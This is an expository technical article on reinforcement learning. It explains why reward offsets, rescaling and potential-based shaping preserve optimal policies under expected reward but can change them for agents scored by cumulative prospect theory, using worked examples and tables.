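# Reward offsets, reference points and reward shaping under prospect-theoretic objectives

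## Expected reward, prospect theory and what invariance means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In the standard theory, the agent maximises expected reward, meaning the average total over many runs. Under this objective, two different sets of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so a designer can shift the rewards, or add hints that speed up learning, without changing what the agent ends up doing.

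*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) developed cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model of how people choose between risky options, from the pair's earlier prospect theory. In this model, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and distort probabilities. Some researchers now train agents to maximise a CPT score instead of expected reward. Shifting the rewards can turn a gain into a loss for such an agent, so the designer may not be able to shift them without changing which policy is best.

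### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one that looks only at the current state. One run from the start to a terminal state is an episode. The return G of an episode is its total reward, with the reward that arrives t steps in multiplied by γ^t:

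G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 this is a plain sum, and with a smaller γ late rewards count for less.

An example MDP has four states: Start, Good, Bad and End. At Start the agent can play safe, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or gamble, which gives no immediate reward and leads to Good or Bad with equal probability. Good and Bad each have a single action, which ends the episode with a reward of 5 from Good or 0 from Bad. With γ = 1, the agent is choosing between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) used this choice as a test problem. The gamble has an expected return of 2.5, so an agent that maximises expected return gambles. With γ = 0.7, the reward of 5 is discounted to 3.5 because it arrives one step later, so the gamble's expected return drops to 1.75 and playing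 safe is optimal.

### Two changes that make no difference to expected reward

A change to the rewards is policy invariant if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The simplest such change is an offset, which adds a constant b to the return of every policy. Expectation is translation equivariant, meaning that E[G + b] = E[G] + b, so every policy's expected return shifts by b and the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the ranking.

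The constant has to be added to the return, though, because adding a constant to each reward does not always have the same effect. In the four-state example with γ = 1, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the optimal policy. Playing safe takes one step and now brings 1, while gambling takes two steps and now brings 0.5 on average. Adding a constant to each reward is equivalent to offsetting the return only if all episodes have the same length, or if they never end and γ is below 1.

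The other change is reward shaping, in which the designer adds hints to the rewards because the real reward comes late or rarely. Careless hints can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle got a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's toy version, each step gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then total +1 instead of −2, so without discounting the agent does better going back and forth forever than collecting the reward of 100 at the goal.

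Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that is safe in every MDP. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. In the bicycle example, it adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for the step back. The theorem is that the shaped and original MDPs have the same optimal policies.

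The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. After discounting, the shaping term at step t is γ^(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − γ^tΦ(s_t). The term at the next step starts by subtracting γ^(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)), the quantity that the previous step has just added. Over an episode of T steps only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the first of these is zero, the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀). Policies don't affect the starting state, so they all lose the same amount and their ranking is unchanged. For a given starting state, shaping is therefore an offset with b = −Φ(s₀).

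In the four-state example, let Φ be 1 at Start, 4 at Good, and 0 at Bad and End, with γ = 1. With shaping, playing safe returns 2 + (0 − 1) = 1. The lucky gamble returns (4 − 1) + 5 + (0 − 4) = 4, and the unlucky one returns −1. Each return is 1 lower than before, so the gamble's expected return is still 0.5 higher than the safe choice's.

Invariance depends on the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T). In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, as Bahrpeyma (2026) states in a review of the theory in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In a task with episodes, the standard remedy is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how nonzero terminal potentials can change which action is optimal. In its example, the agent starts in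 a state with potential 0 and can enter one of two terminal states. The first gives no reward and has potential 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. After shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward for any γ above 10/99. If the designer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the potential must also be set to zero at the state where it stops, whatever that state's usual potential, because the state is then terminal.

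Klassen points out that the subtraction holds for every policy, not just the optimal ones, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. The subtraction also gives a way to choose Φ. If Φ(s) equals the best expected return obtainable from s, the best expected return from every state in the shaped problem is zero, which makes learning easy. A designer does not know that function in advance but can guess at it. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, a decent guess is Φ(s) = −d(s)/0.8, where d(s) is the distance from s to the goal.

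Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward of any other form may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse and colleagues later characterised all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The shaping proof has two steps, and only the second depends on expectation. First, the shaping terms cancel along each trajectory, so every return falls by the same amount. This is arithmetic and holds whatever the agent maximises. The second step uses translation equivariance to conclude that the ranking is unchanged.

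### The CPT value

To compute a CPT value one first fixes a reference point x₀. An outcome x above it is a gain and an outcome below it is a loss. (Experimenters have set x₀ in several ways, from plain zero to the delays under an existing traffic-light timetable.) A value function v then converts the difference y = x − x₀. With the median estimates of Tversky and Kahneman it is

v(y) = y^0.88 if y ≥ 0, and v(y) = −2.25 (−y)^0.88 if y < 0.

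The exponent 0.88 gives diminishing sensitivity on both sides of the reference point, so the step from 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 10 to 11. The factor 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, λ.

Probabilities go through a weighting function, one for gains and one for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61),

and w⁻(p) is the same expression with 0.69 in place of 0.61. Small probabilities come out too large and moderate or large ones too small. A 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, an even chance about 0.421. For losses an even chance gets 0.454.

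The word "cumulative" refers to what goes into w. Prospect theory in its original form transformed the probability of each outcome separately, and it could then rank an option above another that was plainly better. CPT transforms the probability of doing at least this well, or at least this badly. For a random outcome X with finitely many values x_i, the decision weight of x_i is

- for a gain, π_i = w⁺(P(X ≥ x_i)) − w⁺(P(X > x_i));
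- for a loss, π_i = w⁻(P(X ≤ x_i)) − w⁻(P(X < x_i)).

The CPT value is the sum of π_i v(x_i − x₀) over all the outcomes.

With x₀ = 0, the certain 2 has weight 1 and value 2^0.88 = 1.84. In the gamble, the 0 contributes nothing and the 5 contributes 5^0.88 × w⁺(0.5) = 4.12 × 0.421 = 1.73. So a CPT agent chooses the certain 2, while an expected-reward agent chooses the gamble.

Neither option includes a loss, so λ did not enter the calculation. For a case with both gains and losses, Tversky and Kahneman use a die roll in which the player receives the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. With their median parameters and x₀ = 0, the calculation is as follows.

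| Outcome | Value v | Decision weight π | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.84 | 0.239 | 1.155 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 0.097 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.085 | 0.156 |
| −1 | −2.25 | 0.105 | −0.235 |
| −3 | −5.92 | 0.119 | −0.702 |
| −5 | −9.27 | 0.231 | −2.140 |

The total is −1.44, so a CPT agent would rather not play, even though the game pays 50 cents on average. The decision weights add up to about 0.87 rather than 1, which can happen whenever a game has both gains and losses, because CPT uses a separate weighting function for each.

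The standard parameters are medians of individual fits to the choices of only 25 graduate students. Tversky and Kahneman paid them a flat fee of $25 to choose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) complain in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that much of the later literature simply assumes parameter values from earlier studies.

The choice of parameter values can change an agent's behaviour even in tiny problems. Lepel and Barakat trained a CPT agent, with an exponent of 0.6 and a λ of 2.5, on the two options and again on their mirror image, a certain −2 against an even chance of −5 or 0. The agent took the sure gain but gambled on the losses, the pattern usually associated with prospect theory. With the standard parameters, the sure loss scores −4.14 and the gamble −4.21, so the agent would choose the sure option both times.

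Tversky and Kahneman also found direct evidence that people do not ignore offsets. They asked which amount x would make an even chance of −50 or x as attractive as an even chance of −20 or 50. The median answer was 112. They then added 70 to each of the three fixed amounts, which made every outcome a gain. Someone who ignored offsets would have added 70 to their answer too, giving 182, but the median was 149. Loss aversion explains most of the gap, because x had to make up for a larger possible loss in the first question, while the second involved no losses.

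### Why give an agent such an objective

Tversky and Kahneman offered their theory as a description of human choice and explicitly not as a standard of rationality, so building it into a machine needs a separate reason. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015), the first paper to combine CPT with reinforcement learning, argues that a system that exists to serve people should value outcomes as those people do. Its example is traffic signals. Drivers judge a delay against what they are used to, and a controller that minimises the average delay can miss what bothers them. In the paper's simulations, a controller trained on the CPT value of delays settled on a different policy from one trained on the average. It also achieved the highest CPT value, but that only confirms that the training worked, not that drivers would be happier.

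Prashanth and colleagues also argue that inflating small probabilities guards against errors in the model of the environment. They note that an expected-reward agent choosing between a sure 11 and a chance of 10,000 switches to the gamble when that chance rises from 0.001 to 0.002. This second argument looks weaker than the first, because a CPT agent also has a switching point, at a different probability.

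Lepel and Barakat motivate their approach by the need to match human attitudes to risk in applications such as personalised pain treatment. They assume the value and weighting functions are already known from surveys, experts or behavioural studies, and leave learning them to later work.

Lepel and Barakat, like Prashanth and colleagues, use a whole-return objective, which applies the CPT value once, to the distribution of the agent's total reward. Unlike expected return, the CPT value of a return does not obey a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward plus the value of what follows. Most learning algorithms rely on that split. The best policy under the CPT objective may have to randomise, and it may have to take account of the rewards so far, since an agent just short of its reference point can have reason to act differently from one far above it. Lepel and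 Barakat prove that such a policy need depend only on the current state, the time and the reward accumulated so far.

Other researchers keep a step-by-step structure by scoring each reward separately or by applying a prospect-theoretic score recursively, and shaping affects those objectives differently. Below, "CPT agent" means an agent that scores its whole return, unless a passage names one of those other objectives.

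## Why adding a constant can change the best policy

The CPT value is not translation equivariant, because it depends on where outcomes lie relative to the reference point. Adding a constant can therefore change which policy is best.

### An offset is a hidden move of the reference point

CPT(X; x₀) denotes the CPT value of a random outcome X with reference point x₀. The formula uses the size of an outcome x in two places. The value function takes x − x₀ as its input, and the decision weights depend on the probability of an outcome at least as good, or at least as bad, as x.

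Now add b to every return. The difference becomes (G + b) − x₀, which is the same number as G − (x₀ − b). The probabilities stay as they were, because adding the same b to all returns leaves their order alone. So the agent scores every episode as if the returns had stayed put and the reference point had dropped by b:

CPT(G + b; x₀) = CPT(G; x₀ − b).

If the designer raises x₀ by b at the same time, the two changes cancel and the agent behaves as before. If the designer leaves x₀ at zero, the offset changes which outcomes count as losses, because zero is the line between gains and losses for a CPT agent with that reference point. For an expected-reward agent, the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary.

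The table shows how much an offset matters when the agent chooses between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. It gives the CPT values for the standard parameters and x₀ = 0. The last column is the gamble's certainty equivalent (the sure amount the agent would find exactly as good) minus the offset. If offsets made no difference, this column would be constant.

| Offset b | Certain option | Gamble | Better option | Certainty equivalent of the gamble, less b |
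|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.92 | −4.21 | gamble | 2.96 |
| −3 | −2.25 | −1.91 | gamble | 2.17 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.77 | certain | 1.70 |
| 0 | 1.84 | 1.73 | certain | 1.87 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 3.40 | gamble | 2.01 |
| 5 | 5.54 | 5.58 | gamble | 2.05 |

A prospect-theoretic agent prefers the certain option only when the offset b is between about −2.6 and 1.5, and gambles otherwise. The gamble's expected return is 0.5 higher than the certain option's at every b, so an expected-reward agent always gambles.

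The gamble wins by a wide margin at the low end of the range, with an offset of −5, but by only about 0.01 at the high end, with an offset of 2. A learning algorithm that estimates CPT values from sampled episodes would struggle to detect so small a difference.

Rewards the agent has already collected also act like an offset. Suppose it always collects a reward of 5 before it reaches the choice. Its total return is then 5 plus whatever follows, so it gambles, although it would have chosen the safe option without the earlier reward.

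Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use this effect to control an agent's behaviour. They add an initial amount c₀, called stock, to the return. The agent sees the current state and a running stock, which is c₀ plus the rewards so far, rescaled to allow for discounting. Because the policy can respond to the stock, a designer can change a trained agent's behaviour by changing c₀. In the Atari game Pong, they trained one agent and then used the stock to specify which final score it should reach. That agent maximised an expected utility (the average of some function of the return) rather than a CPT value, but the offset had the same role, and here its effect on behaviour was intended.

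### Three causes, each sufficient alone

CPT differs from expected reward in three respects: the kink in the value function at the reference point, the curvature on either side of it, and the weighting of probabilities. Any one of these can break the invariance. In the table below, the kink rows use a linear value function with a λ of 2.25 and undistorted probabilities. The curvature rows use an exponent of 0.5, a λ of 1 and undistorted probabilities. The weighting rows use the standard weighting functions with a linear value function and a λ of 1, and their certain option has a reward of 2.2 instead of 2.

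| Cause | Offset b | Certain option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | gamble |
| Kink | −2 | 0 | −0.75 | certain |
| Kink | −5 | −6.75 | −5.63 | gamble |
| Curvature | 0 | 1.41 | 1.12 | certain |
| Curvature | −5 | −1.73 | −1.12 | gamble |
| Weighting | 0 | 2.2 | 2.10 | certain |
| Weighting | −5 | −2.8 | −2.27 | gamble |

**The kink.** With the kink alone, the certain option is best for b between −3.2 and −0.8. In that range the gamble can end in a gain or a loss, and the loss counts 2.25 times. The score is the expected return minus x₀ when all the returns are gains, and 2.25 times that when they are all losses, so the ranking is the same in both cases. The kink alone can therefore change the ranking only if the returns include both gains and losses either before or after the offset is added.

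The usual definition of loss aversion also covers only bets that start from the reference point. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, define it as refusing any even chance to win or lose the same amount δ from that point. An agent with a kinked but otherwise linear value function refuses such a bet at the reference point x₀. If δ is added to both outcomes and to the option of not betting, the agent becomes indifferent.

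Tversky and Kahneman's data fit this pattern fairly well. Their subjects wanted about two dollars of extra gain for each extra dollar of possible loss, but only $0.97 and $1.35 in the two problems where an offset made every outcome a gain. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a model without a reference point cannot explain why such a small shift has such a large effect.

Curvature can change the ranking even when every outcome is a gain both before and after the offset. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, the agent switches from the certain option to the gamble at b = 1.125. Economists measure aversion to risk at a point by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), where u is the function that turns outcomes into values. For a gain y with exponent α, the coefficient is (1 − α)/y, which is large just above the reference point and shrinks as the gain grows. A positive offset therefore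 makes the agent less averse to risk.

Curvature also makes the agent switch at 1.5 in the example with the standard parameters. If the value function were linear there, the gamble would score 2.10 against 2 with no offset and would remain the better option at every positive offset. The exponent of 0.88 lowers the gamble's relative score near the reference point just enough to reverse the ranking.

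**Weighting.** With no offset, the better outcome of the gamble has a weight of 0.421, so the gamble is worth 2.10. With an offset of −5, each outcome is a loss or zero, and the weighting function applies to the worse one, giving it a weight of 0.454. The gamble is then worth 2.73 more than its worst outcome. The offset would therefore make an agent switch from any certain amount between 2.10 and 2.73 to the gamble. The certain reward of 2 is outside this range, so the table uses 2.2.

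It may seem that using the same weighting function for gains and losses would solve the problem, but it makes things worse. With the gain function on both sides, the gamble is worth 2.10 among gains and 2.90 above its worst result among losses. The two functions have to mirror each other:

w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p).

Under this condition, the better outcome gets the same weight on either side of the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's data contradict this. For an even chance, the condition requires one weight to be above a half if the other is below, but all 25 of their subjects had both weights below a half.

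*Gain-Loss Hedging and Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet, 2023) gives a more general account by comparing CPT, with a value function made of two straight lines, to the Choquet integral, which applies one system of weights to the whole range of outcomes. The Choquet integral of the sum of two payoffs equals the sum of their Choquet integrals whenever the payoffs are comonotonic, meaning that one never rises between two situations while the other falls. A constant b is comonotonic with every payoff, so adding b to a payoff adds b to its Choquet integral.

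CPT guarantees this additivity only if no situation combines a gain from one payoff with a loss from the other. Adding a negative offset to a gamble with possible gains violates this condition. In an example from Bastianello and colleagues, someone is indifferent between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 in one situation and nothing in another. If both options then pay 10 less in the second situation, the person may prefer the formerly sure option, which now pays 10 or 0, to the gamble, which now pays 20 or −10. They call this gain-loss hedging, because the loss cancels a gain in the first option but not in the gamble.

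### Mirroring the rewards is a different change

In Lepel and Barakat's experiment, which can look like a test of offsets, a CPT agent took the sure gain but gambled on the mirrored losses. They trained two other agents on the same choices. One maximised expected return, and it gambled on the gains but took the sure loss. The other maximised the average of a risk-averse exponential function of the return and took the sure option both times.

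Mirroring multiplies the rewards by −1, which makes the certain option −2, whereas an offset of −5 would have made it −3. The expected-return agent switched from the gamble to the certain option when the rewards became losses because mirroring reversed the order of the expected returns, to −2 for the certain option and −2.5 for the gamble, which no offset could have done.

With a true offset of −5, the expected-return agent would have kept gambling and the exponential agent would have kept playing safe, but the CPT agent would have switched to gambling. Lepel and Barakat used an exponent of 0.6 and a λ of 2.5, which give a certain −3 a score of −4.83. The gamble scores no worse than −3.28, because their weighting function gives an even chance a weight below a half. Their agent is therefore also sensitive to offsets, although the experiment demonstrates the reflection of preferences between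 gains and losses.

### Objectives that ignore offsets

Some objectives that take account of risk are nevertheless immune to offsets. One is expected exponential utility, which the cautious agent in that experiment maximised. For a positive constant a, it scores a policy by the average of −e^(−aG). With an offset,

E[−e^(−a(G + b))] = e^(−ab) · E[−e^(−aG)].

The factor e^(−ab) is positive and the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. The certainty equivalent, −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aG)], rises by exactly b, a property called translation equivariance. With a = 0.5, the value used in the experiment, the gamble of 5 or 0 is worth a sure 1.23. An offset of b raises this to 1.23 + b and raises the certain option from 2 to 2 + b.

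Among smooth, increasing functions u of the return, only exponential and straight-line ones give an expected utility with this immunity in every MDP. Suppose that offsets never change the ranking. Then u(x + b) and u(x) rank all gambles alike, which for expected utilities requires

u(x + b) = m·u(x) + n,

with an m above zero and an n that depend only on b. Differentiating once gives u′(x + b) = m·u′(x), and differentiating again gives u″(x + b) = m·u″(x). Dividing one by the other shows that the Arrow–Pratt coefficient at x + b equals the coefficient at x, so it must be constant. As Vaidanis and Kountouris note, a function with a constant coefficient is an exponential, up to a multiple and an added constant. If the coefficient is zero, the function is a straight line. The power functions of CPT belong to neither group.

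The same two families turn up in the theory of planning. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, dynamic programming can optimise only linear and exponential utilities exactly. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state without taking into account the rewards so far. This works only if those rewards, which act as an offset on the rest of the episode, don't change which action is best.

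Distortion risk measures are also immune. They leave the returns as they are and change only how much each part of the distribution counts. Let F⁻¹(τ) be the τ-quantile of the return, the level that separates the worst fraction τ of episodes from the rest. Marthe and colleagues write the score, which they call a distorted mean, as

∫ β′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ,

where τ runs from 0 to 1 and the function β rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. An offset raises every quantile by b. Since the weights β′(τ) integrate to 1, the score rises by b too.

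The best-known member of this family is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the gamble is all zeros before the offset is added. The gamble therefore scores b and the certain option scores 2 + b, so the agent chooses the certain option at every offset. *The randomly distorted Choquet integrals with respect to a G-randomly distorted capacity* (2025) shows the same property for a wider class of measures, in which the distortion can be random.

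Nonlinear probability weighting breaks translation invariance only when an objective splits the outcomes at a reference point and treats the two sides by rules that don't match. CVaR distorts probabilities severely, giving no weight to the better outcomes, but it is still translation invariant. These examples count against a common explanation of why CPT is not. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) attributes CPT's failure to the nonlinear weighting itself, which it describes as usually incompatible with translation invariance.

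CPT becomes a distortion risk measure once all three causes are gone. According to Lepel and Barakat, this requires a linear value function with no extra weight on losses, and weighting functions that satisfy the mirror condition. The reference point then only subtracts a constant from every score. These conditions also remove most of what makes CPT distinctive, since the agent has no loss aversion and its treatment of rare losses determines its treatment of rare gains. In Lepel and Barakat's example, no distortion risk measure can represent someone who is extremely pessimistic about rare losses and mildly optimistic about rare gains.

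### Rescaling the rewards

Adding a constant to every reward can change how a CPT agent ranks policies, but multiplying every reward by a positive constant k does not if x₀ = 0 and the value function has the same exponent for gains and losses. With an exponent of 0.88, v(ky) = k^0.88 v(y) for both gains and losses. The decision weights depend only on probabilities and on which outcomes are gains, and scaling changes neither. The CPT value of every policy is therefore multiplied by the same factor, k^0.88.

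Tversky and Kahneman chose the power function because people's valuations grew roughly in proportion to the stakes. Their median subject valued an even chance of winning $50 at $21, of $100 at $36 and of $200 at $76. In their theory, valuations are exactly proportional to the stakes only if the value function is a power function.

Both provisos matter. Suppose the exponents are unequal, at 0.5 for gains and 1 for losses, with a λ of 1 and undistorted probabilities. An even chance of winning 4 or losing 1 scores 0.5, so the agent accepts the bet. Multiplying both amounts by nine lowers the score to −1.5, so the agent refuses.

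A reference point other than zero has to be rescaled together with the rewards. If it stays where it is,

CPT(kG; x₀) = k^0.88 · CPT(G; x₀/k),

so the agent behaves as if someone had divided its reference point by k. Take x₀ = 5 and the standard parameters. The agent prefers the gamble of 5 or 0 to the certain 2, as it did with an offset of −5. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the reference point to 2.5. The certain option now scores −2.25 and the gamble −2.48, so the agent plays safe. A designer who changes the unit of reward without changing x₀ can reverse a choice in this way.

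Exponential utility has the opposite pattern, since rescaling the rewards can change the best policy but adding a constant cannot. Multiplying the rewards by k has the same effect as multiplying a, the constant that sets the agent's caution, by k. With a = 0.5, the agent chooses the certain option under the original rewards but gambles when they are divided by ten, because the gamble is then worth a sure 0.23 and the certain option 0.2. Under expected return and the distortion risk measures, neither change affects the best policy.

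Discounting rescales the remaining return even if the designer does nothing. In Ávila Pires and colleagues' method, the running stock plus the future return at step t equals the original total divided by γ^t. The method therefore needs an objective whose ranking does not depend on that factor. A CPT value with x₀ = 0 and equal exponents meets this requirement, but its probability weighting is still an obstacle to ordinary dynamic programming.

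### Bonuses paid at every step

So far, the constant has been added to the return. Designers more often add a constant c to each reward, such as a small penalty to discourage wasted steps. Without discounting, this changes the return of a T-step episode by cT, which is not a constant offset if the policy affects T. The change can therefore alter the best policy even for expected-reward agents. In the four-state example, where gambling takes one step more than playing safe, these agents switch to playing safe if c is below −0.5.

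In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a paper on reward functions written by language models, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a repeated bonus can make an agent prefer longer episodes or put off finishing the task. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which policy is best. Their automatic check raises a warning if the average reward, including bonuses, is above 0.5 while the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes. They present this check as a rule of thumb, not as proof that the agent is exploiting the bonus.

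For a CPT agent, a per-step bonus shifts returns relative to the reference point and also adds more reward to longer episodes. With the standard parameters and x₀ = 0, an offset of 0.5 leaves the certain option ahead, with a CPT value of 2.24 against 2.20 for the gamble. A bonus of 0.5 per step gives the certain option the same 2.24 but raises the gamble to 2.61, because the gamble lasts two steps and the bonus is added at each. A designer who wants a true offset can add the whole constant on the first step of every episode, where no policy can affect it.

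Even where a per-step constant is a true offset, the offset can be much larger than the constant itself. In a discounted task that never ends, c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 per step is an offset of 5. In undiscounted episodes of exactly 100 steps, a penalty of 0.05 per step is an offset of −5. Neither offset changes the best policy for an expected-reward agent. If only the choice between the certain 2 and the gamble affects the rest of the return, either constant makes the CPT agent with x₀ = 0 gamble instead of taking the certain 2.

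## Potential-based shaping when the whole return is scored

With a fixed start state s₀ and a potential of zero at every terminal state, potential-based shaping adds the same offset, −Φ(s₀), to every return, because the potentials of all other states cancel. For a CPT agent that scores the whole return, this moves the reference point from x₀ to x₀ + Φ(s₀) and has no other effect on how the agent ranks policies.

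Shaping can therefore preserve the best policy under CPT. If Φ(s₀) = 0, every return stays the same, and so does the CPT value of every policy. Otherwise, shaping shifts every return by −Φ(s₀), and the designer can cancel the shift by lowering the reference point by Φ(s₀). Even without that correction, the shift may be too small to change which policy is best.

The cancellation also limits how much shaping can help. Lepel and Barakat's learning algorithm adjusts the policy using only the total return of each sampled episode. If Φ(s₀) = 0, shaped and unshaped episodes have the same total return, so a policy that depends only on the state and time learns exactly as it would without shaping. Shaping can speed up only algorithms that use individual rewards, for instance to estimate the value of each state.

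### Three potentials for one choice

In the four-state example with γ = 1, the agent chooses at Start between getting 2 for certain and an even chance of 5 or 0. The table gives the CPT values for three potentials of Start, with the standard parameters and x₀ = 0.

| Φ(Start) | Safe return after shaping | Gamble's returns after shaping | CPT value, safe | CPT value, gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
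| 0 | 2 | 5 or 0 | 1.84 | 1.73 | safe |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 or −2.5 | −1.22 | −1.35 | safe |
| 3 | −1 | 2 or −3 | −2.25 | −1.91 | gamble |

The agent plays safe when Φ(Start) is between about −1.5 and 2.6. It gambles when Φ(Start) is 3, unless the designer also moves x₀ to −3, which restores the scores in the first row.

The potential of 2.5 equals the best expected return from Start. Ng and colleagues recommended this choice, and later work repeats the advice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, call it intuitively the best guidance that a function of the state can offer, because the shaped reward is then zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. If outcomes are random, this holds only on average. Here the potentials of Good and Bad would be 5 and 0, so gambling gives a shaped reward of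 2.5 or −2.5 on the first step and zero on the second. An expected-reward agent prefers that average of zero to the safe option's −0.5. A loss-averse agent faces an even chance of winning or losing 2.5, a kind of bet it particularly dislikes.

The recommended potential therefore moves the effective reference point from zero to the highest expected return that any policy could achieve, and only returns above it count as gains. In the table the agent still plays safe, but only by a thin margin. If the safe option paid 1.9, the agent would choose it without shaping (1.76 against 1.73) but gamble with shaping (−1.44 against −1.35). The new reference point is 2.5, the average return from gambling. An expected-reward agent would gamble, but a CPT agent that takes the certain 2 always falls short of that reference point.

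The designer's guess at the best expected return from the start state affects the agent's attitude to risk. Comparing the last two rows of the table shows that an overestimate of 0.5 is enough to change the agent's choice.

### Distance to the goal

In navigation tasks, designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Φ(s₀) is then negative, so shaping raises every return and lowers the reference point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, divided the distance by its value at the start, so the potential there is −1. Their agents had to cross a small grid, in one task through a gap in a line of lava. Shaping adds exactly 1 to the discounted return of every episode that ends at the goal or in the lava.

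Their agents learned from expected reward, so the extra 1 could not change the best policy, but it could change the policy of a CPT agent. Suppose a slow route always returns 0.6, while a fast route returns 0.9 nine times in ten and otherwise ends in the lava with a return of 0. The designer sets x₀ = 0.5, so death counts as a loss. Without shaping, the slow route scores 0.13 and the fast one 0.11. With shaping, death returns 1, a gain of 0.5, and the slow route scores 1.09 and the fast one 1.11. Shaping has made the agent accept a 10 per cent risk of death that it would otherwise have refused.

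The timing of the extra reward matters during learning, even for expected-reward agents. With straight-line distance as the potential, a step into lava halfway along the path immediately earns about 0.5 in extra reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that this potential more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. No invariance theorem covers what happens while an agent is still learning the best policy.

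### Shifting the potential

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. Their original potential gives a small bonus on every step, even for standing still, and they wanted to know whether this explained why some agents got stuck in loops. The loops persisted. For a CPT agent, though, the shift would completely remove the distortion from shaping, because it makes the potential zero at the start and so restores the original returns.

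The same repair works for any potential if the start state is fixed. The designer subtracts Φ(s₀) from the potential of every non-terminal state and keeps the terminal states at zero. This leaves the differences between non-terminal states, which guide the agent, unchanged. The drawback is on the last step. In the grid, the shifted potential is close to 1 just before the goal, so shaping subtracts nearly 1 from the agent's reward on the final move, which weakens the signal for reaching the goal.

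Müller and Kudenko recommend a shift for a different purpose. An agent that learns action values starts with initial estimates, and shaping guides it best if a good step raises the estimate and a bad step lowers it. To achieve this, they derive a constant to add to the potential of non-terminal states. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and initial estimates of zero, their formula gives −100, so the shift raises every return by 100. The original returns all lie between −100 and 0, so a CPT agent with x₀ = 0 would now treat every loss as a gain. For an expected-reward agent, the shift would change only the speed of learning.

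Some designers revise the potential throughout training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential as the agent learns, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result that policy invariance holds under such revisions. Bahrpeyma specifies that each state must have the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived, and that the start state must be fixed. The total shaping in an episode is then minus the start state's potential when the episode began.

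When the potential function is revised during training, the total shaping reward in a CPT agent's return can change from one episode to the next. If Φ(Start) rises from 0 to 3, the agent first learns to play safe and later to gamble, although the task has not changed. The designer can prevent this by holding the start state's potential at zero or by moving the reference point with each revision. All returns in a batch also need the same offset for Lepel and Barakat's algorithm, which sorts them to estimate the CPT value.

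### Random start states

If the start state varies, shaping subtracts a different amount from different episodes. This lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ(s₀), so an expected-reward agent still ranks the policies in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that shaping in tasks that never end is guaranteed to preserve the order of two expected returns if and only if both come from the same distribution of start states. Policies compared in the same task meet this condition.

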